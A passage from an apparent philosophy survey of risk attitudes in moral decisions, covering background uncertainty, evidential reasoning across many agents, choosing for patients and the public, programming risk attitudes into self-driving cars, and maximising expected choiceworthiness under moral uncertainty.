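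The case of the risk-weighted official, who uses r(p) = p², gives a better reason for ignoring the background. If she knew how much value the rest of the world contained, she would choose B whatever the amount, because adding the same value to every outcome doesn't change how her formula ranks the options. If she doesn't know, and her background has a Laplace distribution, she chooses A once b passes about 530. She then knows in advance that learning how much value the rest of the world contains would make her switch to B, whatever the amount. Tarsney describes it as initially implausible that background uncertainty can affect what we are rationally required to do, though he defends the claim.

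The objection that the official should choose B now if she would choose it whatever she learned relies on a form of the independence axiom, which risk-weighted theory rejects. Officials who maximise expected utility seldom face the problem. If A has the greater expected utility given their uncertainty, and the expected utilities are finite, they must prefer A at some levels of the background. For instance, an official whose utility is the square root of the total is less cautious when the total is large.

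### One's own choice as evidence

Wilkinson's argument starts from a dispute about which probabilities matter in a decision. In *Newcomb's problem*, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. *Causal decision theory* ignores what your choice reveals about facts it cannot influence, so it recommends taking both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of each result given that you make the choice. If you take only the opaque box, it almost certainly contains the million, so this theory recommends taking only that box.

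Now suppose the official accepts evidential decision theory. In a large universe, many other decision-makers resemble her and face choices with similar stakes and probabilities. Her choosing A is evidence that they choose A too. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) assumes that morality counts distant effects as much as near ones and adds them up. She should therefore compare many uses of A with many uses of B, and many kinds of caution then favour A, as they did over a series of outbreaks.

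In his own example, Wilkinson compares saving one person for certain with a 1/37 chance of saving 38, and says that 1,000 repetitions are enough for both kinds of caution. That is true for the square root, but the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p² requires about 16,500 repetitions. No finite number works for every cautious theory, as the exponential functions show.

Wilkinson therefore relies on the possibility that infinitely many similar agents exist, which several leading cosmological theories imply. Every option then leads to an infinite total, so we can't compare options by their totals. Instead, he starts from a point in space and time and adds up the differences in value between two outcomes within a growing distance of it. One outcome is better if, wherever we start, its lead stays positive beyond some distance. If the results are independent, the law of large numbers implies that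 with probability 1 the lead of A over B grows without limit. The outcome of choosing A is then almost certain to be better, and attitudes to risk no longer matter.

This argument also rules out declining long shots, which Tarsney permits. With infinitely many similar agents, a one in a million chance of saving a billion people is better than saving 400 for certain, because enough of the attempts succeed.

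### How strong must the correlation be?

The other agents need not choose exactly as the official does. Suppose that a million officials each have a 51 per cent chance of choosing A if she does, and a 49 per cent chance if she chooses B. If their choices and results are otherwise independent, their expected total of rescues is 2 million higher if she chooses A than if she chooses B, while the standard deviation of that total is only about 360,000. Some agents may be disposed to choose the opposite of what she does, but Wilkinson replies that this causes no problem if they are a minority. We have met many people who reason somewhat as we do, and it would be surprising if the rest of the universe were different.

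An evidentialist might say that the official already learns about similar agents from her own desires, so her choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson answers that the choice also reveals how people like her respond to those desires. This seems right, at least if she doesn't already know how she will respond.

The number of similar agents is less certain. Wilkinson argues that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of infinitely many is enough for his argument. He concedes that a cautious theory can resist the conclusion if its utility function has an upper limit, or if its risk function gives no weight to small probabilities. He calls such attitudes extreme, but he supports this with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and disregarding a 1 in 1,000 chance is much less obviously extreme.

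The results must also be sufficiently independent. Wilkinson allows some dependence if the correlation between results fades with distance, which he finds plausible. But if the success of response A depends on whether a certain molecule blocks a certain virus, the result will be the same for every official who faces that virus, however far away. To get independent results, we have to include officials who face different diseases with similar odds. Their situations are less like the deciding official's, so her choice may be weaker evidence about theirs, but weak evidence is enough if there are infinitely many of them.

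Causal decision theorists can reject the argument because they hold that what other officials do is not a consequence of this official's choice, so she should not credit A with their rescues. But those rescues are still part of the world's total value, and since she doesn't know how many there will be, they add to her background uncertainty. Tarsney's argument works with either causal or evidential probabilities, so a causal decision theorist who cares about total value can reject Wilkinson's argument but still faces Tarsney's. Wilkinson also accepts that someone who finds risk neutrality absurd could take his argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

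### From matching verdicts to an obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a utilitarian who accepts expected utility theory can maximise the expectation of any increasing function of total welfare. Tarsney's result implies that, with enough background uncertainty, all these functions recommend A whenever they give finite expectations, but it does not tell her which function to use. She would then be obliged to choose A because B is dominated, not because she must maximise expected value. If she learned that the universe was small and knew almost exactly how much value it contained, she could again choose B. Her obligation also depends on her beliefs about the universe in Wilkinson's argument.

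Expected value theory requires choosing A whether the universe is large or small. Someone who accepts the theory can use both arguments to persuade cautious people in practice, but neither argument shows that A is right because of its expectation. Wilkinson's conclusion also concerns which option is *better*, though he adds that we plausibly ought to do what is best in many cases of helping others, where no prohibitions or special relationships are involved.

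Both arguments also presuppose a way of adding up value. Tarsney's relies on a cardinal scale even though dominance uses only the order of outcomes, because the outcomes he ranks combine the official's rescues with the background, and that ranking already reflects the size of the differences in value between numbers of rescues. Suppose she thinks that saving 1,000 people instead of 400 would make up for the loss of 600 lives elsewhere, and that saving 400 instead of none would make up for the loss of 400. These judgements, which involve no risk, imply that each life adds the same amount, so with enough background uncertainty A dominates B. If she instead thinks that her rescues make up for losses elsewhere only in proportion to the square root of the number saved, the two improvements are worth about 11.6 and 20, and with enough background uncertainty B dominates A.

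## Choosing for other people and acting in a role

In the disease case, the official is cautious or bold with other people's lives. Many philosophers who let people take whatever risks they like with their own savings would still ask whether she may do the same when the outcome affects others. Thoma (2023) distinguishes three answers in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. On the *permissive* answer, someone who chooses for another person may use any rational attitude to risk, including her own. On the *required* answer, she must use one particular attitude, whatever she or the other person thinks about risk. On the *deferential* answer, she must use the other person's attitude, if she knows it or can find it out. Thoma assumes that the two people agree about how good and how likely the outcomes are, so they can disagree only about how to treat risk.

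### One treatment, three answers

In Thoma's example, a patient who values every year of life equally can have treatment 1, which shortens his life by two years for certain, or treatment 2, which has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length. Treatment 2 shortens his life by 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral chooser narrowly prefers it. Under the risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p², the 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss counts as only 81 per cent. Treatment 2 is then as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, so treatment 1 is better.

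Suppose a doctor has to choose for him, and that "cautious" means using this risk function.

| Answer | What the doctor must maximise | Neutral patient | Cautious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Life-years, with any rational risk function | Either | Either |
| Required, neutral | Expected life-years | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| Required, cautious | Life-years, with the cautious risk function | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
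| Deferential | Life-years, with the patient's risk function | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |

Only the neutral version of the required answer gives expected value theory. *Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) defends it for donors, arguing that we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare when choosing between lotteries that affect others. Health economists often follow the same rule. They measure the value of a year in various states of health by asking people about choices without risk, then compare policies by the expected number of quality-adjusted life-years. As Thoma points out, this amounts to being risk-neutral on patients' behalf, whatever their own attitudes to risk.

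A doctor who defers to her patients loses her freedom too, but the function she is given differs from patient to patient. Sometimes she must still maximise an expectation. Suppose the patient has 20 years left and always maximises the expected square root of the years he will get. Treatment 1 then scores √18, or 4.24, and treatment 2 scores 0.9 × √20 + 0.1 × √2, or 4.17. The doctor must maximise the expectation of the patient's function and choose treatment 1, although neither she nor the patient thinks the function measures how good the years are.

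### What deference respects

Intuition does not settle which answer is right. Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to someone's known attitude to risk, whereas the philosopher Luc Bovens finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would choose for themselves. Thoma also cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020), who found that the decisions people make for others have little to do with what they predict those others would decide. People also do not consistently choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. Only the permissive answer implies that most people are choosing as they should, but most people could be wrong.

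Bovens appeals to the chooser's sense of responsibility, since she may feel she can't let a disaster happen on her watch. Thoma replies that if the point were only to spare the chooser distress, she would no longer be choosing purely on the patient's behalf. So Bovens must mean that the chooser may decide which attitude to risk to take. But then it is unclear why she is allowed to be more cautious than the patient but never bolder.

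The two main arguments for deference are that a patient's attitude to risk partly determines which gambles are in his interest, and that respecting his autonomy requires choosing as he would. Thoma thinks that whether they succeed depends on what kind of attitude an attitude to risk is. Suppose the doctor picks treatment 2 for a patient who would have picked treatment 1, and the patient is lucky and loses nothing. According to Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, attitudes to risk are desires about chances, so the patient may have wanted security for its own sake and not got it. According to Buchak, all he ultimately wants is years of life, and his caution is his way of pursuing them, so he got everything he wanted.

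If attitudes to risk are desires, any reason to respect a patient's wishes about outcomes seems to apply to his attitude to risk too. On Buchak's view, the doctor promotes the patient's good whichever reasonable attitude she uses, so his interests give her no reason to use his. His autonomy might still give her one, but not every habit of choice deserves deference. Thoma imagines someone who always takes the left-hand one of two equally good heads of lettuce. A person shopping for him has no reason to do the same. Caution may be more important to who someone is than this habit, but a cautious person can still be happy for someone more daring to act for her.

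Nicholas Makins argues that doctors should defer even if Buchak is right. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, explains Makins's argument with a patient who always takes the safest option but wishes he didn't, because he knows he misses benefits by being so cautious. It is doubtful that his doctor should copy an attitude he regrets. Makins therefore proposes that doctors follow the attitudes to risk that patients want to have. A preference about one's own attitude to risk is a desire even if the attitude itself is not, so doctors who already defer to patients' desires have a reason to defer to this one. Makins adds that acting on desires we endorse is what makes us autonomous, and that these desires are probably a better guide to our wellbeing than our immediate ones.

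This avoids Buchak's objection, but it helps only if the patient has a view about his own caution. Many patients have probably never thought about it. A patient may also want one attitude for himself and another for his doctor. Thoma's cautious person, for example, welcomes a daring agent but doesn't wish to be daring herself. If deference rests on a patient's wishes, the relevant wish seems to be about how the doctor should choose for him.

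### Caution as the default

Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, we should use the other person's own attitude to risk when we know it. Often we don't, and then we must assume that he has the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason". In one of her examples, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should apply ice, since we can't be sure that he would accept the risk of using heat.

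Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak suggests caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is reasonable but near the limit. A 50% chance of a gain is then worth a sixth of the gain, so r(½) = 1/6. If r is a power of p, treatment 2 is as bad as losing about 4.3 years for certain, and a doctor who doesn't know the patient's attitude must choose treatment 1.

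Buchak defends the default on the grounds that nobody could reasonably complain that such a choice was too risky, whereas someone could complain about a bolder one. But a patient could also complain that his doctor passed up a good chance on his behalf, and Thoma notes that Buchak's 2017 defence doesn't explain why this complaint matters less. Hecht, whom Thoma cites, argues that boldness is permissible when a gamble might lift someone above the threshold of a minimally decent life. For someone already below that threshold, the safe option may only guarantee that he stays there.

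Buchak has since offered another justification, which treats the person's possible futures as if they were different people with competing claims. Treatment 2 is like a policy that takes 18 years from one person in ten and nothing from the other nine. If we should give priority to people who are badly off, perhaps we should also give priority to the future in which the patient is badly off. In a talk in July, Buchak (2026) argued for a tight connection of this kind between taking risks for someone and distributing benefits and burdens across people. From this connection she derives a schema for principles that cover both known and unknown attitudes, and the schema can be filled in several ways.

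Thoma asks why, on the earlier version, the claims of a patient's worst-off possible self should justify caution but stop doing so once we learn that the patient is bold. Another difficulty is that only one of these selves will ever exist, so no self really loses out for another's gain. The argument may also be circular. Buchak previously used the cautious default to argue for giving more weight to the interests of the worse off, by asking what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. She can't also use priority for the worse off to justify the default. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects two assumptions of Buchak's previous argument, including the assumption that people who don't know their position should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

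### Adding up people or outcomes first

The Risk Principle covers choices for one person. When a choice affects several people, we can add up their welfare in each outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, or apply it to each person's prospects and then add up the results. If we are risk-neutral and use the same probabilities for everyone, the order makes no difference, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Otherwise, the order can change which option ranks higher.

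Mogensen illustrates this in a 2022 version of his paper with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both use the risk function r(p) = p². We can give each of them a welfare of 5, or toss a coin to give one of them 11 and the other 0. If we add up welfare first, the toss is better because it guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10. But each of them values the toss at only ¼ × 11 = 2.75, so if we apply the risk function first and then add, the toss is worth 5.5 and the safe option 10.

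In the disease case, the order has the opposite effect. If the official applies the formula to the total number saved, r(p) = p² favours B. Suppose instead that she applies it to each patient's prospects, that only survival matters, and that B saves 400 people chosen by lot. The scores then add up to 250 for A and 160 for B, so she must choose A. Any risk function that always rises with probability gives the same result, because A gives every patient a better chance.

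People who favour equality could deny that 11 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5, so Mogensen also gives an example that doesn't depend on how we value equality. It divides Allais's gambles between the two people, using a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea, Beom-seok | $1m, $0 | $5m, $1m | $0, $1m |
| Gamble F: Afryea, Beom-seok | $1m, $0 | $1m, $5m | $1m, $0 |

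If each person's welfare is the square root of the amount they get in millions of dollars, both prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain, and gives Beom-seok a 10 per cent chance of $5 million instead of an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F produce the same pair of amounts and differ at most in who gets which. If it doesn't matter who gets which, E and F have equally good outcomes on every ticket.

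Mogensen concludes that *consequentialists*, who hold that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do, have no reason to prefer F, although someone who respects the two people's attitudes does, because both of them want F. So a rule that adds up everyone's risk-weighted welfare does not simply promote good outcomes, and has to be justified by something like what we owe to each person.

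This conflict also gives some support to the required answer. Thoma reports a result by Nissan-Rozen and Fiat that only a single risk-neutral or risk-averse attitude for everyone can satisfy both ex ante Pareto, applied to people's preferences, and a principle that forbids choosing an option when another is certain to bring a higher total and a more equal distribution. They accept that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine the argument. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) objects to Buchak's theory of distribution on similar grounds, since her method can recommend choices that everyone opposes and choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

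### When it is uncertain who will exist

We don't know future people's attitudes to risk, so Buchak infers that decisions which mainly affect them, such as those about climate change, should be very risk-avoidant. Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that this has a disturbing implication. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare may have to prefer early extinction to the survival of humanity, because survival could go very well or very badly. In a simplified example, survival has a 70 per cent chance of producing a total welfare of 100 and a 30 per cent chance of producing −100, while early extinction produces 0. Survival has an expectation of 40, but with r(p) = p² it scores −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is better.

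Pettigrew takes the result as a reason to doubt the method of combining a theory of value with a theory of risk and accepting whatever conclusion follows, not as a reason to recommend extinction. He applies a single risk function for the whole group to total welfare. This function is an average of everyone's risk functions that gives more weight to cautious people.

Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes does not support this procedure, because it permits E when both people prefer F. In a 2023 response, Pettigrew argues that we need to justify to people only our choice of risk function. On his view, we may settle the probabilities and the value of outcomes on other grounds, but consequentialism does not determine which attitude to risk to use. Mogensen objects that if only the pursuit of good outcomes matters, there is no moral reason to favour the risk functions of the people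 affected over any other reasonable one. And if we do owe people a justification, it seems inadequate to tell Afryea and Beom-seok that E is as good as F by their shared risk function, when E and F tie under every risk function.

If we instead begin with each person's prospects, the problem is that some people may never exist. Someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, so Mogensen argues that a person's risk-weighted welfare is undefined if she might not exist. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have little bearing on the distant future. We could give non-existence a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds this no more credible than giving logic a temperature.

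Another option is to group outcomes by who exists in them, add up each person's risk-weighted welfare within each group, and apply the formula again across the groups. Mogensen presents a counterexample by Timothy Luke Williamson with three equally likely states and two gambles, G and H, which differ only in whether a third person, Csaba, exists in state 3.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
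| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Does not exist under G; 1 under H |

Under G, different people exist in each state, so the formula applies to totals of 4, 10 and 10 and gives 4 + 4/9 × 6, or about 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so we have to evaluate those states together. Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's prospects are also worth 2.5, and Csaba's are worth 0.25. H scores 4 + 4/9 × 1.25, or about 4.56. The rule therefore ranks H below G, although H only adds a person with a life worth living.

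Mogensen knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when the population varies. This undermines one reason for being cautious about the long-run future. Pettigrew's conclusion still applies to a utilitarian who is cautious about total welfare for some other reason, because total welfare and its risk-weighted expectation are defined however many people exist.

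### Spreading a risk over taxpayers

A government may have a reason, which its citizens lack, to be risk-neutral about money. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind considered a public project whose returns are independent of people's other income. If the government spreads the project's gains and losses across enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk becomes negligible. The government can then judge the project by its expected net return, even if every taxpayer is risk-averse.

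Suppose the project's return has variance σ², and n people with the same income share it equally. Each person's share has variance σ²/n². A person's *risk premium* is the amount of expected gain she would give up to be rid of the risk. If she maximises the expectation of a smooth utility function, her premium for a small risk is roughly ½aσ²/n², where a is her absolute risk aversion. Adding up the premiums of all n people gives

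n × ½aσ²/n² = ½aσ²/n.

If twice as many people share the project, the total cost of the risk is about half as large.

For example, suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $200 million, so its expected gain is $50 million. Suppose also that everyone has $50,000 and maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. If a town of 10,000 people shares the project equally, each person gains $30,000 or loses $20,000. Their risk premiums add up to about $60 million, which is more than the expected gain, so the town should refuse. The premiums add up to about $6.2 million in a city of 100,000 and about $620,000 in a city of a million, so both cities should accept.

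The result depends on several conditions:

- The return must be independent of people's other income. If it tends to be high when they are already doing well, the total cost includes roughly a times the covariance between the project's return and a person's income, which doesn't shrink as n grows.
- The government must really divide the gains and losses, and each share must be small compared with a person's income. If a dam bursts, the people in the valley below bear most of the loss.
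- The effects must be divisible. Polluted air harms each person who breathes it, however many others breathe it too.
- People must evaluate small risks in the way that the formula assumes. Someone who uses r(p) = p² and considers her share by itself values it at −$75 million divided by n. The total is therefore −$75 million however many people share the project. If her other income is uncertain and smoothly distributed, her premium again shrinks faster than her share.

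Adding up premiums also treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, so the theorem does not show that a government should ignore who gains and who loses. It doesn't apply to the disease case either, because the official can't divide a death among a million people.

### Promises and mandates

Sometimes a role specifies both the value function to use and how to treat risk. Suppose a client hires a fund manager to maximise the expected value of her fund at the end of the year, and the manager agrees. He can guarantee $1.04 million or take a gamble with equal chances of $1.2 million and $900,000, which has an expectation of $1.05 million. He must take the gamble, even if he would not do so with his own money. Neither of them needs to believe that each dollar is worth the same or that risk aversion is a mistake.

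The function here comes from an agreement, not a theory of value. Someone who takes on such a role seems to become obliged to follow its instructions, as Thoma says of people who choose for a patient. There may be a moral reason to keep promises, but that reason does not determine what is promised. If the client had asked for the greatest expected return with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a loss, the manager would have to decline the gamble.

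Such a requirement applies only to people in the role, and it ends when the client changes her instructions. Other duties can override it, for instance if the best investment is a fraud. Most mandates are less exact. A trustee who must act in a beneficiary's interest, for example, still has to decide what counts as a benefit and how much risk to accept, so the choice between the permissive, required and deferential answers arises again.

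### Designing many choices at once

The terms of a role can also leave open which choices to consider together. Thoma raises this question about machines in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. She argues that as long as artificial agents aren't morally responsible, they act as proxies for people. The *moral proxy problem* is to decide which people they act for. They could stand in for *low-level agents*, such as the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise have faced each choice separately, or for *high-level agents*, such as designers and regulators, who settle many choices at once.

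In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many human coordinators would choose to save the one for certain, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer must fix the same response for 100 independent cases of this kind, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable to program the safe option.

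She gives a similar example with a car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, and if it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average but risks a worse accident. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying causes about 300 deaths and changing causes about 200. The chance that changing causes more than 250 is about 0.7 per cent.

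The reasoning resembles the arguments from long series, but a designer does not need to be persuaded to treat her decision as part of a series, because she makes all the choices in a single decision. Her choice is also consistent with the cautious driver's, because they are different people facing different decisions.

Thoma sees drawbacks to both options. If cars follow their owners' attitudes to risk, perhaps through a setting, more people will almost certainly die. If designers impose risk neutrality, owners must live with choices they would not have made, on matters about which reasonable people disagree. The designers could not defend neutrality as a way to solve a coordination problem, because what one car does doesn't affect the results for the others. Thoma notes that designers using standard methods build artificial agents to maximise the expectation of a specified objective, which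 is the policy that the high-level view supports.

As with the outbreaks, the risks must be largely independent, and shared software can make them dependent. If every car runs the same program, and that program might underestimate the speed of approaching traffic, the designer faces one large gamble, and the size of the fleet gives her no reason to be risk-neutral about it.

In Thoma's lane-changing example, neither the car's owner nor its designer bears the risk, since she stipulates that the car's passenger is safe either way. If each member of the public is as likely as any other to be the pedestrian or one of the two people in the other car, changing lanes lowers everyone's chance of being killed by a third. Anyone who cares only about surviving will prefer that, however cautious they are, so in this case even a deferential designer should program the car to minimise expected deaths.

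## Uncertainty about which value function is correct

So far, the official, the doctor and the designer have been unsure only about facts. People are also often unsure which moral theory is true, and so which value function they should use. Even if morality requires everyone to maximise the expectation of one correct function, a person who doesn't know which one still needs some way to choose.

The most popular proposal treats moral theories like possible states of the world. Suppose a person divides her *credence*, or degree of belief, among the theories T₁, …, Tₙ. Let Cᵢ(A) be the choiceworthiness of option A according to Tᵢ, which is how strongly her reasons would support A if that theory were true. The *expected choiceworthiness* of A is

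P(T₁)C₁(A) + … + P(Tₙ)Cₙ(A),

where P(Tᵢ) is her credence in Tᵢ. William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that when we can compare these numbers across theories, an option is appropriate exactly when its expected choiceworthiness is maximal. By "appropriate" they mean what a rational and morally conscientious person with her beliefs would choose. The rule is thus one version of the view that rationality requires us to act on our beliefs about value. It also makes the function relative to the agent, since two people who divide their credence differently must maximise different sums, even though at most one theory is true.

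In one of their examples, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne (a human) and Charlotte (a chimpanzee). If Anne gets the whole vial, she will have a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she will have 100. If they share it, each will have 49. Susan is sure that the patients' welfare should be added together, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

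| Option | Chimpanzee welfare doesn't count | It counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both theories, so Susan is certain that it isn't the best option, yet every other option seems reckless. If she always followed the most probable theory, she would never split the drug.

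The rule of following the theory in which one has most credence also depends on how we count theories. Someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival would follow utilitarianism. But if she split her credence in utilitarianism equally between two versions of it, she would have to follow the rival, even if both versions gave the same advice as before. Choosing whichever option is most likely to be right avoids this problem, but MacAskill and Ord show that it can lead a person through a series of swaps to an option that every theory ranks below the one she started with.

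### Comparing the scales

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which eating meat scores +1, because the meal is a little nicer, and a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which it scores −100. Abstaining scores 0 on both. Eating meat then has an expected choiceworthiness of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3,

so she should abstain. Now divide all the second theory's numbers by 100. Eating meat scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4, so she should eat it.

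Dividing by 100 only changes the second theory's unit. That would never alter a choice with a single value function, but it can when there are two and only one is rescaled. Changing one theory's zero still doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option's score. The choice depends on how a unit on one scale compares with a unit on the other. In this example, she should eat meat as long as it is less than 7/3 times as bad on the second theory as it is good on the first. Neither theory provides this comparison, because each ranks options only by its own standard.

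Sometimes it is easy to compare value across theories. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everyone's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about the value of everyone else's wellbeing, so we can use that agreement to put both theories on one scale.

Brian Hedden argues in *Does MITE Make Right?* that there is usually no principled way to put different value functions on a common scale. He considers someone who is unsure whether the value of a world is its total happiness or its average happiness. She can increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If the average is now x, the total would rise by 6 billion times x, while the average would fall by x/2. If she maximises expected value using these numbers unadjusted, she should increase the population unless her credence in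 the total view is below about one in 12 billion. That seems absurd, but if we multiply the average by some number to give it more weight, we need to justify our choice of number.

Andrew Sepielli once suggested matching the theories' scales by using outcomes on which the theories agree. In a world with one person, the total and average views both hold that raising her happiness from 4 to 10 is three times as great an improvement as raising it from 2 to 4. We could therefore give these improvements the same size on both scales. But the two views also agree about these ratios in a world with two equally happy people. If we match the scales for one person, the total view gives each improvement in the two-person world twice the size that the average view gives it. So we can't match the scales in both worlds, as Hedden points out, and Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

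In Hedden's population case, what she should do can depend on the population size at which we match the two views' scales. If we match them at 6 billion people, halving the average is as bad on the average view as losing 3 billion times x in total happiness is on the total view, and she should increase the population if her credence in the total view is above 1/3. If we match them at 24 billion, the equivalent loss is 12 billion times x, and the threshold is 2/3. So if she finds the two views equally likely, she should increase the population on the first matching but not on the second.

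Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory as having the same amount at stake in each choice. This sets a common scale, but it removes much of the reason for weighing theories by their stakes. When there are two options and no theory ranks them equally, his proposal gives the same advice as choosing the option most likely to be right. In the meat example, it would always recommend eating meat, however wrong that is according to the second theory.

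Jacob Ross instead explained comparisons through the choices they would make rational. On his account, the claim that ordering veal is a hundred times as bad on Peter Singer's theory as it is good on the traditional theory partly means that a person should avoid veal once her credence in Singer's theory passes about 1 per cent. Hedden objects that this is circular if the rule is meant to tell us which choices are rational. We could still use the rule to extend judgements about some cases to others, but he doubts that we have many such judgements.

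MacAskill and Ord accept that their rule doesn't apply when choiceworthiness can't be compared across theories, and they suggest that total and average utilitarianism may be such a pair. A person divided between those two views would then have no expected choiceworthiness to maximise.

### The argument from analogy

Even with a common scale, taking the expectation needs a justification. MacAskill and Ord argue mainly that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. We don't use one decision theory for biology and another for the weather, so it would be arbitrary to use a special one for morality.

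Even if moral truths are necessary, it makes sense to have credences in moral theories and to act on them, as it does with mathematical claims, which are also necessarily true or false. Someone who has not calculated the thousandth digit of π should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is 7. She should then be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is, assuming that each dollar is worth the same to her.

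In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is uncertain about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which they find bizarre.

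These examples make it hard to defend a special rule for morality, but they don't establish that we should be risk-neutral about choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Whatever rule is correct for uncertainty about facts is also correct for uncertainty about morality.
2. When we are unsure of the facts, we should maximise expected *value*.
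3. So when we are unsure which moral theory is true, we should maximise expected choiceworthiness.

MacAskill and Ord support the second premise by calling expected utility theory the standard account of empirical uncertainty. But that theory allows a person to maximise the expectation of a curved function of value. If the same is allowed under moral uncertainty, she may maximise the expected square root of choiceworthiness, provided choiceworthiness is always positive.

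MacAskill and Ord don't claim to have ruled this out. They assume the risk-neutral version of expected utility theory for clarity, and say that if Buchak's theory is correct for empirical uncertainty, we should use it for moral uncertainty too. Their argument therefore supports the claim that if we ought to be neutral about risks to value when we are unsure of the facts, we ought to be neutral about risks to choiceworthiness when we are unsure which moral theory is correct. The first half of that conditional needs separate support.

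### The agent's caution and the theory's

Ittay Nissan-Rozen (2015) argues in *Against Moral Hedging* that a morally motivated person need not maximise expected moral value. His counterexample separates the agent's own attitude to risk from the one a moral theory prescribes, and he attributes the rule's failure to the assumption that we can compare moral value between theories.

A variant of the disease case shows how the two attitudes can differ. Suppose an official has equal credence in two theories and knows all the relevant facts. Programme X has a value of 1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Programme Y has a value of 400 on both. X has an expected choiceworthiness of 500 and Y of 400, but an official who maximises the expected square root of choiceworthiness prefers Y. Both theories might require her to be neutral about risks to lives. That requirement covers uncertainty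 about what her programmes will do, and neither theory has to include another for people who doubt the theory itself. She can therefore be cautious about moral uncertainty without violating either theory's requirement.

An argument like Harsanyi's can rule out some of this caution. Suppose programme X′ reverses X's values, so that it is worth 0 on the first theory and 1,000 on the second. The cautious official prefers Y to X and to X′. By independence, she also prefers Y to a coin toss between X and X′. But if both theories are neutral about empirical risk, the toss is worth 500 and Y is worth 400 on each theory. She therefore prefers an option that is worse on every theory she takes seriously.

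It is hard to see what moral concern could justify that preference. If she must never have such a preference, and she satisfies the axioms, she can't prefer Y to both X and X′. With equal credences and a common scale, she also has no reason to treat X and X′ differently, so she should prefer both to Y. This argument supports risk neutrality about choiceworthiness without relying on the analogy. It has no force against someone who rejects independence, and it assumes that the theories are risk-neutral about value.

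Stefan Riedener proved a more general result, which Hedden compares to Harsanyi's theorem. If each theory's ranking and our judgements about what morally uncertain people should do all satisfy certain axioms, we can choose a value function for each theory so that the options we judge better have higher expected choiceworthiness. However, we choose the scales to fit the judgements. If the official prefers Y to X but X′ to Y, we can represent her as giving the second theory a larger unit. The theorem then provides an expectation for her to maximise, but no independent reason to accept those scales.

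### An expectation of what?

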